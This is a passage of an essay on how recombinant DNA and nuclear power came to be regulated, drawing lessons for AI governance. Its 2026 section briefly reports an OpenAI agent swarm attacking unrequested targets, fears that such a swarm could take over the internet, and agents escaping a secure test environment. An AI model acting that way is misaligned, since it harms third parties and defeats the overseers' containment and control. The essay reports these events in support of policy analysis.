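NIH issued guidelines on 23 June 1976, after what Maxine Singer, an Asilomar organiser, described as a year and a half of intensive committee work. The Federal Register notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* acknowledged that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. Researchers could now use a laboratory of roughly the moderate type for the monkey DNA only if independent animal tests had confirmed that the bacteria were feeble. Otherwise they needed one of the few maximum-containment laboratories.

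### Whom the rules bound

The National Institutes of Health (1976) announced that the guidelines took effect the same day for its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies later required the researchers they funded to comply as well. But the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that the guidelines were never law. An agency could cut off a scientist's funding, which was a serious threat to most academic biologists. Companies spending their own money could ignore the guidelines, though most said they would follow them.

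Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed the first American law on recombinant DNA. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there for moderate-risk work, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, opened public hearings on the day NIH released its guidelines. The city council asked for a halt to the riskier experiments and appointed eight residents to study the question, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. After months of testimony, they recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council turned these recommendations into an ordinance that applied to everyone in the city, regardless of who funded the work.

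Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend the rules to private laboratories. Biologists lobbied hard against them. In the autumn of 1977, Senator Edward Kennedy withdrew support for the strongest bill, which he had sponsored, after new experiments suggested that bacteria sometimes recombine DNA in similar ways in nature. None of the bills passed. Britain began requiring notification of recombinant DNA work in 1978, and the first binding international rules, two European Community directives, came in 1990.

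### Why the rules loosened, and what that proves

By then most of the original American restrictions had gone. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. Biologists also discovered that year that long stretches of non-coding DNA interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so a random piece of animal DNA would rarely work in a bacterium. In a test that NIH scientists published in 1979, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus did not infect mice that ate them or were injected with them. In revisions that took effect in January 1979 and January 1980, NIH exempted many experiments and moved most work with the standard strain to the lowest level of physical containment.

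Some people conclude that precaution held research back only a little and was easy to reverse. The pause lasted about seven months, but the guidelines were a greater burden. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took a team to Porton Down, a British military research site, because the rules required a maximum-containment laboratory to clone the human insulin gene. Because of contamination, they cloned the rat gene instead. A rival group had meanwhile made human insulin in bacteria using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines treated more leniently, and American regulators approved the product in 1982. On the whole, these burdens look small next to the harms the scientists feared. But the rules were easy to reverse largely because they were not law. NIH could amend its guidelines as evidence came in, while Congress might have taken far longer to repeal a statute.

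Others conclude that the alarm was a mistake. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon ridiculed the danger in print. The absence of harm in the first few years does little to support this view, since containment might have prevented harm. The later record is much better evidence. If researchers perform an experiment *n* times without harm, and would have noticed any, the 95 per cent upper limit on the risk per experiment is about 3/*n*. A thousand safe experiments still allow a risk of 3 in 1,000, and a million lower the limit to 3 in a million. Once laboratories around the world were doing routine cloning with little containment, a large risk became very hard to believe.

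That evidence covers ordinary cloning, but not everything on the 1974 list. NIH still requires special approval before anyone clones genes for the deadliest toxins or gives a dangerous microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need. Nobody in 1974 had the later record, either, and pausing for a few months to investigate a possible epidemic can be sensible even if there turns out to be no danger.

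### What the scientists left off the agenda

Some historians think both lessons focus on the wrong thing. J. Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University argues that the scientists at Asilomar decided which dangers to consider, and that this mattered more than how well they managed them. They defined the problem as accidental release from a laboratory, a subject they were expert in. The organisers deliberately set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. In Hurlbut's view, people now remember the meeting as a model of responsibility, which supports a habit of letting scientists say what is coming while the public and its laws catch up. Kennedy had made a similar complaint in 1975, when he said that the scientists were making public policy and doing so in private.

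The critics have a strong case that the agenda was too narrow. The Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make weapons, including germs resistant to antibiotics, and Soviet scientists attended Asilomar. Berg later defended the narrow agenda by saying that a few days were barely enough to settle laboratory safety, and he was probably right. It's less clear that keeping the public out improved the rules. In Cambridge, eight residents heard the evidence and arrived at nearly the same policy as the biologists, and many biotechnology companies later settled there.

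About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, with biological weapons and AI now on the programme. They produced 27 "entreaties", or appeals for action, instead of a single statement, on subjects from pathogen research to synthetic cells. The wider agenda answers part of Hurlbut's criticism. But in 1975 one funder was ready to turn a single set of recommendations into rules, and no single body could do the same with 27 appeals to different audiences.

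### How AI writers use Asilomar

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, examined in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whether the conference was a good example of acting early on a technological danger. The scientists were only months ahead of the feared accident, not decades, because several groups were already planning the experiments, according to the 1974 letter. Michael Vermeer's RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), compares AI with genetic engineering, nuclear technology, the internet and encryption, and emphasises how much early agreement on risks and norms helped the geneticists.

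AI researchers also met at Asilomar, in 2017, and drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, which include a promise to avoid cutting corners on safety in a race. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all signed, but the race went ahead.

### September 2026: AI companies ask for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Unlike Berg's group, who had only a hypothesis when they wrote, Amodei could also point to a near miss.

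Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law hindered such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Hassabis, who lead or chair three rival developers, endorsed the general idea within nine hours.

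Washington was much less receptive. President Trump dismissed the efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner. Some House Democrats asked to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) reported that senators on the Commerce Committee held bipartisan talks that OpenAI supported more than its rivals did. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Johnson was promising "steady hands" but no legislation at the end of the month.

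Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted much more than the companies did. Their bill, which they summarise on one page in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Employees of several leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

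The companies also faced a legal obstacle that Berg's group did not. On 18 September four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the executives' public agreement was an illegal deal among competitors to offer customers a worse product. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering safety talks, while Altman saw no need to wait for one (Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The plaintiffs said they did not object to companies asking the government for rules (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). The threat of such suits makes a voluntary pause riskier for firms than it was for professors.

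On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. It is a voluntary pledge, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then, and Trump can veto bills the new Congress passes. Also in November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits on AI that improves itself, but called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". As of early December, no federal law had followed from the September appeals.

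### Why biologists found it easier to stop

If anything, the number of actors should make a pause easier to arrange in AI than it was in biology. Berg had to persuade laboratories all over the world, while four companies dominated the events of 12 September. But the biologists' moratorium held internationally, whereas no comparable appeal had come from Chinese AI developers. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

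The two cases differ more in the money at stake. A biologist who waited in 1974 risked losing a discovery to a rival, but there was no product to sell yet. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, Basu reported, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. These sums also make the companies' motives harder to trust. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the man asking everyone to slow down runs the company that is winning, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. This is Hurlbut's objection, but the AI companies have a much larger conflict of interest than the biologists did.

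The biologists could also give their recommendations to NIH, which funded much of the field and could make compliance a condition of its grants. AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, who have shown little interest in imposing such conditions. Only a government could enforce them on AI companies, and it would probably need a law to do so.

Containment may be the hardest part of Asilomar to copy for AI. Participants ended the pause because they had a way to work safely in the meantime, and they could weaken the organism itself. AI developers want more capable systems, and a model too weak to do harm outside the laboratory would be of little use to customers. Test environments also don't reliably contain AI systems. In late September OpenAI said that its agents had again escaped a secure test environment, and it paused training for the second time, Fortune reported.

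### The five facts for recombinant DNA

| | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1973: scientists at a Gordon Research Conference ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards |
| First binding domestic rule | June 1976: NIH guidelines, binding only as a condition of funding; February 1977: Cambridge ordinance, the first American law |
| First binding international rule | April 1990: European Community directives; the first global treaty, the Cartagena Protocol, followed in January 2000 |
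| Harm done by then | No outbreak of disease traced to an escaped recombinant organism |
| What the rules covered | NIH: containment for funded experiments, with the most dangerous ones barred. Cambridge: all such research in the city. Europe: laboratory and industrial use of modified microbes, and release of modified organisms. Cartagena: mainly trade in living modified organisms |

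## Nuclear power: rules before and after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The biologists wrote rules for a hazard that never materialised. Nuclear engineers also had binding rules before any serious accident at a power station, but those rules did not prevent the accidents that followed.

### What existed before 1979

In 1950, scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) warned that a runaway reactor could spread dangerous radioactivity well beyond its site. They proposed keeping the public at a distance that grew with the reactor's power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies but required them to get a permit from the AEC to build a reactor and a licence to run it. The first full-scale American nuclear power station started up in 1957. The first American rules therefore followed a scientific warning, which the usual account of nuclear power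 leaves out.

But the AEC was supposed to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Congress eventually split the two jobs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor licensing in January 1975.

Much less regulation existed internationally. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, could write safety standards, but governments were free to ignore them. European governments agreed a binding treaty in Paris in 1960 on who pays for nuclear damage, and a wider one followed in Vienna in 1963, as Watanabe recounts in *Multilateral conventions*. (It is unrelated to the later Vienna Convention on ozone.) Neither treaty set rules for running reactors. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) explains why nuclear power lacked the binding international safety rules that aviation and shipping had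 long had. A power station stays in one country, and before Chernobyl governments mostly treated its safety as that country's business.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Babcock & Wilcox supplied the reactors at both Davis-Besse in Ohio and Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In these reactors, water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. A tank called the pressuriser keeps the pressure steady, and a relief valve on top opens if the pressure rises too high.

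In September 1977 the valve at Davis-Besse stuck open. Water escaped, the pressure fell, and some of the remaining water began to boil. Steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so its gauge showed a rising level while the reactor as a whole was losing water. The operators apparently trusted the gauge and cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes someone closed a second valve behind the first, which stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the incident did no serious harm.

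Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated. On 1 November Joe Kelly, an engineer at the company, suggested telling customers about the problem. The department responsible for operator training dismissed the suggestion, and one of its staff replied that the operators had done the right thing because everything had come out all right (Devanney, *A Little Background*). In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who was in charge of emergency cooling, sent a much stronger memo, warning that at full power the same mistake could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel.

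An NRC official had warned about the danger of operator error that January. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, sent a separate analysis to the company and the NRC. Nobody passed any of these warnings on to the utilities that ran the reactors.

Thirteen months after Dunn's memo, at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, this time with the reactor near full power. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought it had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the leak continued for over two hours while much of the core overheated.

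President Carter appointed a twelve-member inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually known as the Kemeny Commission, concluded that the core would have survived if the operators had left the pumps alone. It criticised a lack of "closure": people raised safety problems and sometimes studied them, but nobody saw them through to a decision. The NRC had also made little use of a major 1974 study of reactor risk, which found that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks regulators worried about. The Kemeny Commission noted that, on the study's figures, the industry should already have expected such an accident.

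The memos look clearer in hindsight than they did in 1978. Nobody has counted how many other memos expressed as much concern about problems that never caused an accident, so it's hard to say how unreasonable it was to neglect these ones. But four separate people saw the same hazard, and the remedy was a page of instructions to operators.

Like Three Mile Island, Davis-Besse was a near miss. The Kemeny Commission cited a projection of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles of Three Mile Island, which meant about an even chance of none. It judged severe but short-lived mental stress to be the main health effect. Engineers learned little about the valve from Three Mile Island that they could not have learned from Davis-Besse. But Three Mile Island wrecked a reactor, at a cost of at least $1 billion, and for several days the country watched officials contradict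 one another about whether to evacuate. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days before the accident.

### What Three Mile Island changed

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year while it worked out new requirements. It demanded better operator training, an engineer on call for every shift, and control rooms that displayed the reactor's condition more clearly. It also required emergency plans for everyone within about ten miles of a plant. At Three Mile Island the planning zone had extended only two miles, and during the accident NRC officials considered evacuating people up to 20 miles away.

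In December 1979 the utilities also set up their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and compares their performance. INPO has no legal powers and relies on pressure from other utilities, which know that an accident at one plant can damage them all.

It's hard to tell how much safer this made American reactors. By 1979 they had run for about 400 reactor-years, with one meltdown at a large commercial plant, and they have run for roughly 4,500 more without another. That record is encouraging but not conclusive, because even if the risk had never changed, there would be about a 1 in 12 chance of the only meltdown falling in the first 400 reactor-years.

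No treaty followed Three Mile Island, but the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States jointly asked the IAEA to convene a group to draft a convention on nuclear safety cooperation and emergency assistance. Experts who met in 1982 thought negotiating one would take too long, so they chose to write advisory guidelines first, which governments might later use as the basis for a treaty. The comparison of four crises overlooks this request when it treats the accident as one that other countries learned from without seeking an international agreement.

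### What Soviet engineers knew about the control rods

Operators slow a reactor by inserting control rods that absorb neutrons. The rods at Chernobyl had sections of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, water, which absorbs some neutrons, filled the bottom of its channel. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out. An emergency shutdown could therefore make an emergency worse by speeding up the reaction in the lower part of the core for the first few seconds. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

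Engineers found this effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which used the same type of reactor. The chief designer told the other plants and promised to change the design, but never did. The designers also planned to limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but never imposed the limits. Most people who knew about the flaw apparently thought the conditions in which it mattered would never arise.

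The Chernobyl accident happened on 26 April 1986, during a test at low power with almost all the control rods withdrawn. In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a group of IAEA safety advisers wrote that inserting the rods was "probably a decisive contributory factor", though they could not be certain what started the surge in power. When Soviet experts explained the accident in Vienna in August 1986, they did not mention the design flaw in the rods and blamed mainly the operators. The advisers withdrew much of that criticism of the operators in 1992. They also pointed to a 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor that had already revealed weaknesses in the design, and to the lack of a strong, independent Soviet regulator.

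In 1978 the United States had a separate nuclear regulator, the NRC, whose staff had the Davis-Besse analysis. Independence was evidently not enough, because nobody at the NRC was required to decide what to do about the warning.

### What the Chernobyl treaties covered

Soviet officials initially said nothing while fallout drifted over Europe. By August 1986 they had reported 31 deaths, 203 people with acute radiation sickness and 135,000 evacuees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. The Peace Palace Library's *30 years after Chernobyl* cites a World Health Organization report that estimated that up to 4,000 people could eventually die.

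In May, the IAEA's board called for two conventions. Experts from 62 countries drafted them within five weeks, finishing in mid-August, and governments adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The first requires a country to promptly report any accident that could send radioactive material across a border, including the time, the place and what it knows about the release. Accidents involving nuclear weapons are exempt, though governments may report them voluntarily. The second sets out how countries ask for help and offer it.

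Diplomats could move this quickly partly because the IAEA had already issued guidelines after Three Mile Island, on assistance in 1984 and on notification in 1985. The assistance guidelines were provisions that two governments could adopt even during an emergency. The preamble to the IAEA's assistance convention acknowledges them, and the IAEA's record of the negotiations reprints both sets of guidelines beside the working drafts. The drafters clearly had earlier texts to work from, though this doesn't prove that they copied any particular clause. This is good evidence for Chatham House's advice to prepare texts before a crisis. The five-month figure also leaves out several years of work that began after the near miss at Three Mile Island.

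Neither convention made any reactor safer. The AI executive in Stuart Russell's anecdote expected a Chernobyl-scale disaster to get governments to regulate, but after Chernobyl itself, governments first agreed to notify each other of future accidents. People had suggested a treaty on reactor safety since the 1960s, and governments adopted one only in June 1994, more than eight years after the accident. The Convention on Nuclear Safety was the first binding treaty on the safety of nuclear installations, according to the IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety*. It covers civilian nuclear power stations on land and requires each country to maintain a regulator and submit a report every three years for the others to review. The lawyers who drafted it called it an "incentive convention", and it has no penalty for poor performance.

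The Soviet government modified the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors, adding fixed absorbers and speeding up the emergency shutdown. Nuclear operators also founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, modeled on INPO.

### Fukushima produced no new treaty

The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. Here too the operator had a warning. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, far above the plant's defences, but managers asked for further study instead of building a higher wall.

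Japan replaced its regulator and shut down its reactors, and Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power. Internationally, governments agreed only on a non-binding IAEA action plan. Switzerland then proposed amending the 1994 convention to require safety improvements at existing plants. The United States and others objected, and in 2015 the parties settled for a declaration with no legal force.

Fukushima did less damage outside Japan than Chernobyl did outside the Soviet Union, and governments already had treaties on notification and assistance. The Swiss amendment would also have imposed costs on plants that were already running, and governments had found it much easier to promise to notify each other of accidents.

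### Did the accidents lead to excessive rules?

Many people who oppose strict AI rules cite nuclear power as a technology that frightened governments stifled with regulation. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, uses the history to argue for preventing accidents. It cites statistical work associating Three Mile Island with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and adds that countries were over 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before.

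American orders for reactors had collapsed before either accident. Utilities ordered 41 in 1973 but only 13 from 1975 to 1978, and they eventually cancelled every one ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the oil shock, and reactors had become much more expensive. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus calculated in 2016 that, among reactors finished before Three Mile Island, construction costs excluding interest nearly tripled between those begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972.

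The accident hurt reactors that were still under construction. Ninety-two had permits in 1979, and utilities completed about half of them, often after expensive redesigns and at high interest rates. It is unclear how much of the extra cost came from safety rules. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision, which can rise because of new rules or poor management. Without a reliable breakdown of these causes, the American evidence supports the modest claim that Three Mile Island deepened a slump that had started about five years earlier.

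The case is stronger for Chernobyl. The economists Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang compared the growth of nuclear power in different countries before and after 1986, and found that the slowdown occurred almost entirely in democracies. They estimate that the world has 389 fewer nuclear plants as a result. They also calculate that each additional plant saves an average of about 816,000 years of life by reducing air pollution, mainly because it replaces fossil fuels. Multiplying the two estimates gives a loss of about 318 million years of life.

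That total is probably too high. Construction starts worldwide peaked in the mid-1970s, so fewer reactors would have opened in the 1990s even without Chernobyl. A projection from the pace of openings before 1986 doesn't account for this. The benefit of each plant also depends on how much the alternative would have polluted, and newer coal and gas plants emit less soot than old ones. But even a tenth of that total, about 32 million years of life, would far exceed the harm from the accident, if the estimate of 4,000 deaths is roughly right.

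These losses came from building fewer reactors, which was the result of public opposition and government moratoriums as well as safety rules. They don't show that training operators or planning evacuations was a mistake. But the Kemeny Commission thought in 1979 that there were already so many rules that companies treated compliance as if it were safety.

The United States is now loosening its nuclear rules. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, directed the NRC to avoid unnecessarily limiting nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations, decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation carry some risk. Nuclear rules have lasted much longer than the recombinant DNA guidelines, which NIH started relaxing within three years, so anyone drafting AI rules after a disaster should expect them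 to last for decades.

### How AI writers use the nuclear cases

In 2022, an AI governance writer drew seven lessons from Three Mile Island but cautioned that a single case is weak evidence. Support for building more reactors fell from about 60 per cent to 45 per cent right after the accident, although earlier American accidents that killed people had attracted far less attention. The writer attributes the stronger reaction to news coverage, the film *The China Syndrome* and distrust of the industry, and suggests that before any AI accident happens, people who want regulation should find allies, prepare proposals and perhaps encourage realistic fiction about AI takeover.

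The advice about proposals fits the history of the IAEA guidelines, but the advice about fiction is riskier, because fear based on a film may lead to rules designed for the accident in the film. In one poll after Three Mile Island, 36 per cent of respondents thought the accident could produce a mushroom cloud, which is physically impossible in a power reactor.

The same writer thinks the NRC's reforms achieved little and that the industry regulated itself better because it had more technical knowledge. But Babcock & Wilcox already had the knowledge in 1978, and the industry only gained a strong financial reason to use it in 1979.

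CNAS appeals to that financial interest when it argues that a large AI accident could destroy public trust and leave the United States behind its competitors, so cutting the government's AI safety staff would be a "self-inflicted wound". The figures on reactor construction are weak evidence for this because of when orders collapsed. INPO is better evidence because the utilities paid for it themselves. The argument may still be less persuasive to AI companies. Utilities and their competitors could burn coal if they gave up on nuclear power, but customers who rely on AI have no obvious substitute and might stay after an accident.

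*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They focus mostly on weapons, arms control and the idea of an IAEA for AI. Work on domestic safety rules is newer. Some of it proposes requiring developers to show that risks stay below set limits before they proceed, and some draws on nuclear law for ways to insure against catastrophic losses. Critics of the comparison object that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that governments don't agree on the danger.

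Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That's a fair reason to study the cases, but it doesn't make any particular proposal more likely to work. Hatz's review includes only works that draw recommendations for AI from nuclear history, so it shows how people use the analogy but not how often it holds.

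One proposal in the review is a system for reporting AI accidents and near misses, with developers deciding in advance which events count. The Davis-Besse incident suggests that reporting is not enough, because the manufacturer and the regulator both knew about it and investigated it. An AI reporting system would also have to name someone who must answer each warning by a deadline and tell every other developer what to change.

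### The five facts for nuclear power

| | Nuclear power |
|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1950: AEC advisers warn that a runaway reactor could endanger people far from the site |
| First binding domestic rule | 1954: US Atomic Energy Act, requiring a licence for private reactors |
| First binding international rule | 1960: Paris Convention on liability, in force 1968; September 1986: first global conventions on accident notification and assistance; June 1994: Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force October 1996 |
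| Harm done by then | 1954 and 1960: no known public deaths from an accident at a nuclear power station. 1986: 31 reported deaths at Chernobyl, 135,000 people evacuated, and perhaps 4,000 eventual deaths |
| What the rules covered | US: construction and operation of reactors, with training and emergency planning added after 1979. Paris: compensation. 1986: warning other countries and helping them. 1994: general safety duties for civilian power stations, with peer review but no penalties |
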